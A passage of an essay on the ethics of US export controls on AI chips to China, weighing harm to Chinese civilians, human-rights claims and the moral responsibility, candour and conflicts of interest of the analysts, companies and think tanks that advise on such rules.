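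Chip controls don't block food, fuel or existing medicines. Unlike a siege, they seldom leave people in China worse off than before, although they do deprive them of gains they would otherwise have had. Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, two critics of Gordon's approach, think governments may impose lesser hardships on civilians for a serious purpose if those hardships don't endanger survival or seriously damage health. Chip controls pass that test today. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a published reply to Gordon, argues that sanctions are not inherently unethical and that the worst ones failed because governments designed and carried them out badly.

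Gordon replies to Christiansen and Powers that the harm depends on how much people have left. Losing $1,000 barely affects a household with $50,000 in shares, but the same loss may leave a poor family without heating for the winter. A shortage of AI chips is closer to the first case as long as hospitals can do without frontier models. It would be closer to the second if AI became as basic to medicine as electricity is. The siege comparison also fits in one respect, because Beijing can give its army first claim on scarce chips.

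Michael Walzer, whose version of double effect most of these writers use, adds that soldiers must try to reduce even the harm to civilians that they don't intend, and must accept some loss themselves to do it. Applied to chips, this would oblige the United States to look for ways to get medical AI to Chinese patients, even at some loss of security or revenue. A Yale fellow writing in Issues in Science and Technology complained that export controls restrict a technology's users, when its harmful uses are what matter. If officials can't separate harmful uses from beneficial ones at the border, Walzer's condition is a reason to keep trying by other means.

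### Fellow citizens and everyone else

Governments owe their own citizens more than they owe foreigners. Few people think American taxpayers do wrong by spending more on American hospitals than on Chinese ones. But a duty to help one's own people first does not justify harming others for their sake. It would be wrong, for example, for a father who buys medicine for his own child before helping a neighbour's to also pay the pharmacist to turn the neighbour away.

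The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that special duties to fellow citizens are mostly a way of dividing up duties that everyone owes to everyone. Dividing them gets the work done better, which is also why hospitals assign each patient to a doctor. On this view, the American government may concentrate on Americans, but it should not make it harder for other governments to look after their own people unless it has a reason those people could accept.

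How much weight foreigners get can reverse a decision. In its first version, the worked example gave the United States a net benefit of $36.5 billion. Suppose the same policy costs people elsewhere $100 billion, another invented figure. The policy then breaks even if each foreign dollar counts for

36.5 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.37

of an American one. An official who gives foreigners less weight than that should support the policy, and one who gives them more should oppose it.

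Equal concern for people in every country doesn't always favour lifting the controls. If a delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe, it benefits people in Lagos and Shanghai as well as Ohio, and counting them equally makes the case for it much stronger. But if the delay is valuable only because it makes America more powerful relative to China, most of that value disappears when people in both countries count equally, because America's gain is largely China's loss. Arguments about preventing repression or war fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people outside America the delay would protect.

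### The right to share in scientific progress

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, recognises everyone's right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the covenant doesn't bind the United States as it binds China. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United States voted for in 1948, contains a similar right but is not a treaty.

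The Article 15 right belongs to people, whereas the equal right to develop AI that Beijing claims belongs to countries. A patient in Chengdu can therefore invoke Article 15, but an army laboratory can't use it to demand faster chips. Because the right is to benefits rather than to a particular product, declining to sell an H200 doesn't in itself violate it, as long as people can get the benefits of AI in some other way.

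The argument has more force for scientists. The covenant also commits its members to respect the freedom that research requires and to recognise the value of international scientific contact and cooperation. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors it explained that the right includes taking part in science as well as using its results. A biologist who can buy an American drug but can't get the computing power to search for a new one enjoys only part of the right.

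The covenant permits limits on its rights if they are set by law, compatible with the nature of the rights and solely for the general welfare in a democratic society. Limits imposed for security could meet the last condition, but limits imposed to stay ahead commercially probably could not. Beijing is also partly responsible for China's limited access to foreign technology, because it restricts H200 imports and keeps its citizens from using many foreign AI services.

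### Whether China is being denied the benefits

Amodei denies that export controls are meant to keep AI's benefits from China, and has written that everyone should be able to share those benefits. In 2025 ChinaTalk's interviewer reminded him that one-sixth of humanity lives in China and asked how the controls fitted his hopes for human flourishing. Amodei answered that an American company could keep a powerful model on its own servers and rent access to Chinese users, who could use it to develop a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently. The company, he said, would block questions about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines.

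This is a serious answer, because the owner of a hosted model can read requests and refuse some of them, which the seller of a chip can't do. So the claim can't hold for general-purpose chips on their own, but it could hold for the policy as a whole if Chinese users got good access to American AI services.

At the end of 2026, a Chinese drug company can't buy the service Amodei described from his own company, because Anthropic bans majority Chinese-owned customers. The ban helps protect Claude from distillation, since any useful answer about chemistry can also be used to train another model. But the more American companies guard against distillation, the less they can offer China in place of chips. Filters also have limits. Much of the knowledge a model needs to design a drug also applies to making a poison, and a developer that blocks every doubtful question will refuse some honest chemists.

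China will still get some of the benefits. It can import a medicine that American scientists discovered with AI, and its researchers can read the published results. But these benefits come later and cost more, and Chinese researchers have little say in which diseases get attention. Amodei's claim is best read as a promise about what the United States and its companies could do, which nobody has yet kept for the newest models.

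The November rule's exemption for recommendation systems is the closest thing to an official attempt to spare civilian uses. BIS justified it by saying that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the exemption doesn't cover anything that generates new content or includes a model that could.

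So officials can exempt civilian uses when they want to. They exempted online shopping and short videos but wrote no similar exemption for hospitals or drug research. A system that looks for tumours in X-rays apparently doesn't qualify, even though, like the exempt system that recommends videos, it doesn't generate anything. Perhaps nobody asked for a medical exemption, or perhaps officials mainly wanted to avoid disrupting large businesses. Either way, the choice of exemptions is weak support for the claim that the policy protects AI's benefits in science and medicine.

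The exemption also shows where such protection becomes difficult. Much of the promise of medical AI lies in models that generate content, such as proposals for new molecules or reasoning about a patient's history. Exempting them would let a developer train a general model and call it medical. Exempting narrow diagnostic tools would be much safer, because a program that only classifies X-rays can't plan a cyberattack. Chinese hospitals may not need this second exemption, since they may be able to rent enough computing power below the rule's threshold. But the United States would give up very little by granting it, which makes its absence harder to defend under Walzer's condition.

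### Whether the controls also protect people in China

The best defence of slowing Chinese AI is that it could protect people in China, whom all these tests treat mainly as the ones harmed. An AI system that escaped human control would kill people in China as readily as people in the United States, and Chinese citizens would be the first to live under a dictatorship that AI had made permanent. If a delay makes either outcome less likely, it protects them too, and they might even choose it if they knew the risks and could vote on it.

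A rough calculation shows how strong this defence could be. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year in China and that the controls delay this by three months, at a cost of 250,000 lives. China has about 1.4 billion people. The controls would save more Chinese lives than they cost, on average, if they lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in China by more than

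250,000 ÷ 1.4 billion ≈ 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600

Many people who worry about AI put the danger at several per cent or more, so the controls would have to remove only a small part of it.

The same calculation can count against the controls. If they raised the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 5,600, for example by intensifying the race or helping to start a nuclear war, they would double the expected loss of life in China. The evidence on racing and on war doesn't establish whether the controls raise or lower the risk. The defence is therefore coherent, but it depends on an effect too small to measure.

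The consent of the people affected would help to settle whether it is wrong to hold back their country's technology. Gordon treats South Africa as a special case because several groups within the black population, which suffered most from the sanctions, explicitly supported them. No comparable movement in China has asked for chip controls, but censorship would make it hard for one to form, so its absence is poor evidence of either consent or refusal.

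The deepest objection is that an American lead could itself be a form of domination. On an account popularized by the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are dominated if someone holds power over them that they can't control, even if that person treats them kindly. Amodei hopes the United States and its allies will have a "commanding and long-lasting lead". Someone in Chengdu would then live under the power of both the Chinese and American governments, and could vote out neither. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan is not to crush adversaries, and that a leading America could be more magnanimous. On Pettit's account, magnanimity wouldn't end the domination, because people in China would still have no control over American power.

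Supporters can answer that a Chinese lead would do the same to far more people, and that American voters and courts restrain their government better than anything restrains Beijing. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to seek the largest lead possible. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* argues that there are other choices, and that the United States could begin by keeping its own AI companies from turning the technology into weapons. OpenAI was already working with the arms company Anduril when the article appeared.

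The United States could make the protective argument more credible by accepting limits. It could publish the conditions for ending the controls, guarantee Chinese patients access to medical AI, and let outsiders inspect how its laboratories use the extra time. Amodei suggested one possible limit when he told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the United States should aim for a two-year lead because a longer one wasn't feasible. A Chinese citizen could at least plan around a two-year delay with published terms. Officials who want a lead "as large as possible" offer no such terms and have a much weaker claim to be acting for that citizen's sake.

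## What advisers on chip policy are responsible for

A few senior officials decide on chip controls, but many more people supply the numbers, drafts and arguments those officials use. BIS employs analysts and lawyers, Nvidia and Anthropic send executives to Washington, and think tanks publish estimates of how far behind China is. If a control wrongs people in China or misleads people in America, each adviser can say that somebody else made the decision, and philosophers disagree about how much that excuses them.

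### An analyst and a threshold

Suppose officials at BIS ask an analyst to draft a rule requiring a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) above 2,400, and to say in the draft that the limit will keep computing power from Chinese weapons laboratories. The analyst works out that those laboratories need about 2.4 million TPP, which they can get from roughly 1,000 Nvidia H20s. Each H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit. A civilian company training a frontier model needs far more, say 1.6 billion TPP. It could get that from about 101,000 H200s, but under the new limit it would need about 676,000 H20s.

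So the limit would barely affect the weapons laboratories but would badly delay the company. Her superiors know this and have told her privately that they want the delay.

The numbers are invented apart from the chips' scores, and the real 2022 rules were less clear-cut, because officials believed that any advanced chip in China might end up serving the army. But the case separates slowing Chinese civilian AI, which may or may not be wrong, from giving Congress and the public a false reason for the controls, which is hard to defend even if slowing China is a good policy. The analyst might be helping with both.

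### Many hands

In *The Responsibility of Advisers*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004) disputes the common assumption that advisers bear no responsibility for decisions made on their advice. He rejects three excuses: that they didn't cause the decision, that they didn't intend the result, and that their role was only to advise. Each contains some truth, but he thinks none can settle the matter by itself.

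In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The analyst who advises on a chip export limit knows what it will do. If she says she had no choice, she probably means that she disliked her options, which Thompson doesn't count as compulsion.

An adviser's best excuse is that a colleague would have written the same rule. That may well be true, since organisations can usually replace people. But if it excuses her, it also excuses the colleague and anyone else who could have replaced her, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore asks whether the rule would have needed her work if nobody else had been ready to do it. Her superiors can't avoid responsibility by pointing to her, either. If an official signs the rule without asking how it affects civilian companies, their ignorance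 is negligent.

Thompson also wants people to be precise about what each person is responsible for. The analyst is responsible for the figure of 2,400 and for any reason she writes to support it, but not for the whole of American policy towards China.

### Degrees of complicity

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it.

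For the analyst, this makes giving the false reason much more serious than calculating the threshold. Her calculation contributes to a slowdown that others will order, but she takes part in the deception itself when she writes that the threshold is meant to stop weapons research.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, grade contributions partly by "centrality", the share of the likely routes to a wrong, weighted by probability, on which the contribution is necessary. If a colleague would write the same number four times out of five, the analyst's draft is necessary only one time in five. She is then less to blame for the slowdown than someone who could not be replaced, though Thompson would still count her as one of its causes. If every analyst in the office is equally replaceable, all of them score low, so centrality is better for comparing people than for assigning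 responsibility for the whole harm.

Responsibility also depends on how many decisions come between a contribution and the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person helped to make the plan. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does paid technical work to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but in different roles. The analyst's role is closer to the planner's if she chose the figure of 2,400 than if her superiors gave it to her.

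Lepora and Goodin combine these factors in a formula, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here means the person acted freely and knew what they were doing. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility and so bears no blame. Suppose the analyst scores 1 for responsibility, the slowdown 0.5 for badness, and her contribution 0.2. Her blame is 0.1 if she doesn't want the slowdown, but rises to 0.6 if she does want it and scores 0.5 for shared purpose.

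It seems odd that a private wish counts five times as much as her work. The second half of the formula also leaves out badness, so wanting a trivial wrong adds as much blame as wanting a massacre. The formula is a useful list of things to consider, but its totals mean little.

### Serving an elected government

The sociologist Max Weber thought an official who considers an order wrong should object to it but, if the superior insists, carry it out as if he agreed with it. *The Bureaucratic Vocation* (du Gay, 2020) defends this as a demanding moral discipline rather than an absence of morals. Politicians answer for policy, and a state whose officials obeyed only the orders they liked would stop functioning.

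A strong argument for an analyst drafting a limit she disagrees with is that Americans elected the president and not her. If she quietly set the limit at 20,000 to protect Chinese companies, she would be overruling the president. So would an analyst who fears AI and sets the limit lower than the government's aims require.

But the argument assumes that voters and legislators can hold politicians to account, and they can't do that if officials give them a false reason for a policy. Courts can do little to help when the policy is an export control. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. The challengers won under a general law on how agencies make decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the relevant parts of that law. Congress and the public therefore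 depend even more on officials to be honest.

Weber's argument is also weaker where officials have discretion. Dobel points out in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* that officials need a coherent account of integrity to carry out their discretionary duties. Choosing a threshold is one of those duties. Under the American Society for Public Administration's code of ethics, public servants should accept individual responsibility for their actions and the consequences, according to PA Times' *It's Part of the Job*. Experts at companies and think tanks can't use Weber's argument at all, because they chose which policy to promote and no elected government can order them to promote it.

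### Dirty hands

Someone might accept that giving the false reason is lying and still think the lie justified. Perhaps the minister believes that openly trying to slow Chinese AI would make Beijing cut off rare earths, and that slowing it could prevent a catastrophe.

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) discusses a politician who opposes torture but orders it to find bombs that will explode within a day. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a crime, because the rule against torture still applies when he has a good reason to break it. This is the problem of "dirty hands". On this view, a minister who lies about chips is guilty of lying even if the lie is justified.

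Walzer distrusts leaders who merely say how much they suffer for such choices, because each of them decides privately how much suffering is enough. He wants the wrong to carry a definite penalty, after which the person's hands are clean again. For the minister, that could mean telling Congress the real reason as soon as it was safe, and resigning. A minister unwilling to do this probably thinks the lie was less necessary than he claims. It is also hard to see a delay of a few months as an emergency like a hidden bomb.

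Walzer was writing about leaders, and he thinks other people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. But Nick (2019) argues that many of the officials around a leader get their hands dirty too. Walzer also describes a firing squad in which some members receive rifles loaded with blanks, so that none of them knows whether he killed anyone. He concludes that if a man believes the prisoner is innocent but takes comfort in the blanks, his belief was not serious. Government offices can divide work in a similar way, with one person calculating the threshold, another writing the reasons for the rule and a third signing it. If the analyst calculating the threshold thinks the reasons are false, it isn't enough to let a colleague write them.

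### What the analyst can do

If the adviser drafts everything as her superiors asked, she contributes a little to the slowdown but participates fully in the deception. She could cite her duty to an elected government to defend helping with the slowdown, but not to defend the deception.

She could narrow the rule so that the military reason for it is true. BIS could require a licence for any AI chip, including the H20, bound for a weapons laboratory or its known suppliers, instead of limiting every powerful chip. That would hinder the laboratories more, at least on paper, and the civilian company much less. Her superiors would probably refuse, since they want the delay. She should still offer it openly as an alternative, because slipping it into the draft would also be deceptive.

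Or she could keep the limit and say openly that it is meant to delay frontier AI in China, including civilian AI, because the government considers such models dangerous. This is probably the best choice, since it leaves the decision with politicians and lets Congress judge it. BIS came fairly close to doing this in November 2026, when it wrote that its rule would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. Being open might provoke Beijing, and lawyers might find that the Act doesn't allow this aim. In that case, officials should ask Congress to change the law.

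If her superiors insist on the false reason, she can object in writing and attach her calculation. They could then not claim ignorance, and a later inquiry would have a record. She can also refuse to write that paragraph, or take the matter to the department's inspector general. But internal dissent works only if someone is willing to listen. According to Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the Commerce Department had reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed.

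Resigning would end her part in the policy, but her draft would still exist. If she left quietly, nobody outside the office would learn that the reason was false, and the office would lose the person who knew it. Resigning makes more sense if she would otherwise have to keep defending that reason, or if she can explain publicly why she left.

### When refusing to advise does harm

Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* begins with a young soldier in a war zone asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Refusing to answer would have kept her from being complicit, but it probably wouldn't have prevented a rape, and it might have left his victims with a disease as well. Slim's (2013) review quotes the book's conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". Lepora and Goodin still want people to recognise, before they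 are too deeply involved to stop, that they need to justify their part in a wrong.

Refusing to advise on chips can also do harm. Supporters of the 2022 rules say Nvidia was able to sell China chips suitable for training because the rules relied on a poorly chosen technical test. Someone who knew enough to choose a better test, but opposed slowing civilian AI, might have used that knowledge to argue for exempting hospitals. If everyone with doubts refuses to advise, officials will hear mostly from people without doubts and from companies with a commercial interest.

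But an adviser's skill can also make a harmful rule more effective. Suppose an expert who opposes the slowdown has a 20% chance of winning an exemption that would halve the harm to civilians. On average, that cuts the harm by 10%. If her work also closes loopholes and so raises the harm by 15%, the result is

0.90 × 1.15 ≈ 1.04

or about 4% more harm than if she had stayed away. Nobody knows the real figures, but she can ask herself which effect is likely to be larger. She should also decide in advance what she would refuse to do. Otherwise she can always tell herself that her replacement would be worse, whatever the government asks of her.

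### Being candid about purpose and uncertainty

An outside adviser might want chip controls because she fears that companies will lose control of AI, while the senator she advises cares mainly about China's army. She can honestly tell him how the army might use the chips, if she believes what she's saying. People often support the same policy for different reasons, and they don't have to give all of them every time they discuss it.

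An adviser who recommends chip controls to a senator on military grounds misleads him if she privately thinks the military benefit is negligible, or if she hides an aim that would change his decision. She can check for such an aim by asking whether she would still want the controls if inspectors could guarantee that no chip reached the Chinese military. If she would, the senator needs to know, because he might prefer to pay for inspectors. He might also want to lift the controls once the military danger had passed, and would be surprised when she opposed him.

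*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, whose author works on the controls, warns researchers that expertise in chips doesn't make someone an expert on China, and advises them to live there for a time if they can.

Being candid about uncertainty is harder, because officials like single numbers. If a minister had asked in October 2026 how much the controls had delayed China's best models, a fair answer would have been about three months, but possibly as few as one or as many as eight. An adviser who says only "three months" leaves out the chance that the policy achieved very little. Advisers should also state what an estimate assumes. If several think tanks calculate the delay using the same relation between compute and capability, their agreement doesn't confirm that relation.

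Advisers may also not be fully candid about China for fear of losing influence. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that people who work on AI policy in Washington adopt tougher views on China because softer ones hurt their standing so much there. That was only the participant's impression, but if it is right, officials will see more agreement among experts than there is.

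### Disclosing interests

Nvidia's commercial interest in selling more chips is well known, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceals nothing by arguing for more sales. Advice he gives in private is harder to check. The Los Angeles Times reported that he met Republican senators behind closed doors in December 2025, and that Democrats complained they had been shut out.

Officials' investments matter as well. In her opening statement at the December 2026 hearing, Warren said that Huang had given $1 million to President Trump's inauguration and $1 million more to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. She also said that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the family of commerce secretary Howard Lutnick evidently held some too. These are a political opponent's allegations, and donations don't prove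 that anyone struck a bargain. But the shares would be a conflict of interest even if nobody acted on them. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or young child, but it exempts the president. If the analyst owned much Nvidia stock, she would have to sell it or step aside before choosing a threshold, while the president could keep any he owned and still approve the sales.

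Anthropic is known to compete with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. Less obviously, much of the evidence on how Chinese companies copy Claude comes from Anthropic's own records. Disclosing the conflict of interest doesn't help readers check that evidence, but letting independent researchers examine a sample of the records would.

Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) accuses the technology industry of using fear of China to escape regulation. That doesn't fit Anthropic very well, because Dario Amodei also wants Congress to regulate American AI companies. It is a much better fit for people who cite China mainly to oppose such laws. The article opens with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in a 2024 essay that America must keep its lead in AI. He later ran a $45 billion AI hedge fund, which collapsed in July 2026. Advisers can acquire a stake in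 a policy after recommending it, so they need to update their disclosures.

Think tanks depend on donors, who may want influence rather than profit. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published extensively on chip controls. Readers of CSET's work should know that Open Philanthropy, which sold no chips, wanted to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had just chaired a national commission on AI and security. Critics of the controls, including Paul Triolo and Alvin Graylin, also have business ties.

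Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough to offset the bias it causes. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

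Thompson would give oversight to people who are both independent and knowledgeable. He admits that these qualities can conflict, because gaining inside knowledge often means depending on insiders. This is a serious problem for chip policy, since many of the people who know most about AI chips work for companies that make or use them. The government could reduce the problem by paying for more experts of its own.

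### Effective altruists and the October 2022 controls

The best-known accusation against advisers on chip policy centres on CSET. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who think that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and many longtermists worry that AI could end human civilisation. Jacob Davis claimed in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (May 2023) that longtermists were "key players" in President Biden's decision to impose the October 2022 controls. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024) went further, claiming there was every sign that CSET had directed the controls.

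The strongest evidence concerns Saif Khan, who repeatedly called for chip controls to curb Chinese progress in AI while he was at CSET. He made the case to the Senate in March 2021. The next month he became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and he still worked there when BIS issued the controls.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress in 2020 to adopt controls on chipmaking tools jointly with other countries, and later held a senior White House post on technology and national security. His duties there probably included advice on such controls, but he left in July 2022 to run the RAND research institute, three months before BIS issued them. Davis also cites February 2023 testimony in which Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow and former export control official, praised the controls. Because Wolf testified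 after BIS issued them, this shows that he approved of them but not that he helped bring them about.

The public record therefore shows that people from CSET, which had effective altruist funding, argued for controls like these, and that at least one of them had a relevant government job when the government adopted them. They probably had some influence, but the record doesn't show who wrote the rules or that the government would have acted differently without them. Gina Raimondo had talked about slowing Chinese innovation as early as 2021. The national commission that Schmidt chaired, with Matheny as a member, recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Davis treats the commission's work as a source of the policy, but Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, CSET's contribution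 may have been important, but nobody has shown that it was essential.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replying to Davis agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls but doubted that Schmidt was a longtermist. The commenter also found no evidence for Davis's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains, saying that most chip factories had spare capacity. In a later discussion, one participant remembered CSET as a calming influence that had shown China to be less advanced in AI than Washington believed. Another answered that export controls were a central example of hawkish policy. Both could be right, because the same researchers can correct exaggerated fears about China and still recommend controls.

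The movement doesn't seem to have had an agreed position. Within days of the October 2022 announcement, Stephen Clare asked on the forum whether the controls would set China back by years or decades, or lead it to build a separate AI industry. Clare also asked how they would affect cooperation on climate change and pandemics, and the risk of war. Weaker economic ties might leave countries with less to lose by starting a war, but a delay could postpone the dangerous moment when one power overtakes another. Clare was surprised that people had discussed these links so little. Most of the movement evidently had no plan, though a few insiders could still have had one.

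Influence isn't wrong in itself. Khan argued for the controls in published papers and before the Senate, which is how advice should work in a democracy. His stated aim was to ensure that democracies led in advanced chips. Davis would have a stronger complaint if advisers had wanted the controls for some other reason and hidden it from the officials they advised, but the documents he cites don't show that.

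### Revising advice when predictions fail

One person who replied to Clare in 2022 expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years. The evidence so far makes such a long delay unlikely. Davis seems to have made the opposite mistake when he wrote that the controls had failed to limit China's AI research. Both views were understandable so soon after the controls began, but anyone who based advice on either should now reconsider it. A control that is worth imposing to delay China by two years may not be worth imposing to delay it by three months.

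Advisers who change their minds should also tell the people who acted on the original advice, and do so as publicly as they gave it. A senator who acted on that advice won't see a correction made in a footnote three years later.

On Thompson's account, failing to correct a known fault is a separate wrong from causing it. The officials who wrote the 2022 chip rule can say in their defense that nobody had yet designed a chip to get around its test of connection speed. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering one, the A800, but BIS didn't replace the test for another eleven months. Anyone who knew about the gap during that time and had the power to close it is more to blame than the officials who wrote the rule.

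To make such failures less likely, Thompson would name the people responsible for watching a policy and proposing changes before anything goes wrong. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals, which he thinks made its report less useful to later officials. BIS could apply his idea by publishing a prediction with each major rule, a date for reviewing it, and the name of the office that will do the review. For the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS could predict how much further behind the best Chinese models will be at the end of 2027, and state how much smuggling and distillation it is assuming.

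A record of predictions would also help officials decide whom to believe. Nvidia's high estimate of Huawei's chip sales in 2025 served the company's interests, but it was probably more accurate than the government's. Officials who tracked such results would still allow for Nvidia's interests, but would take its next estimate of Huawei's output more seriously.
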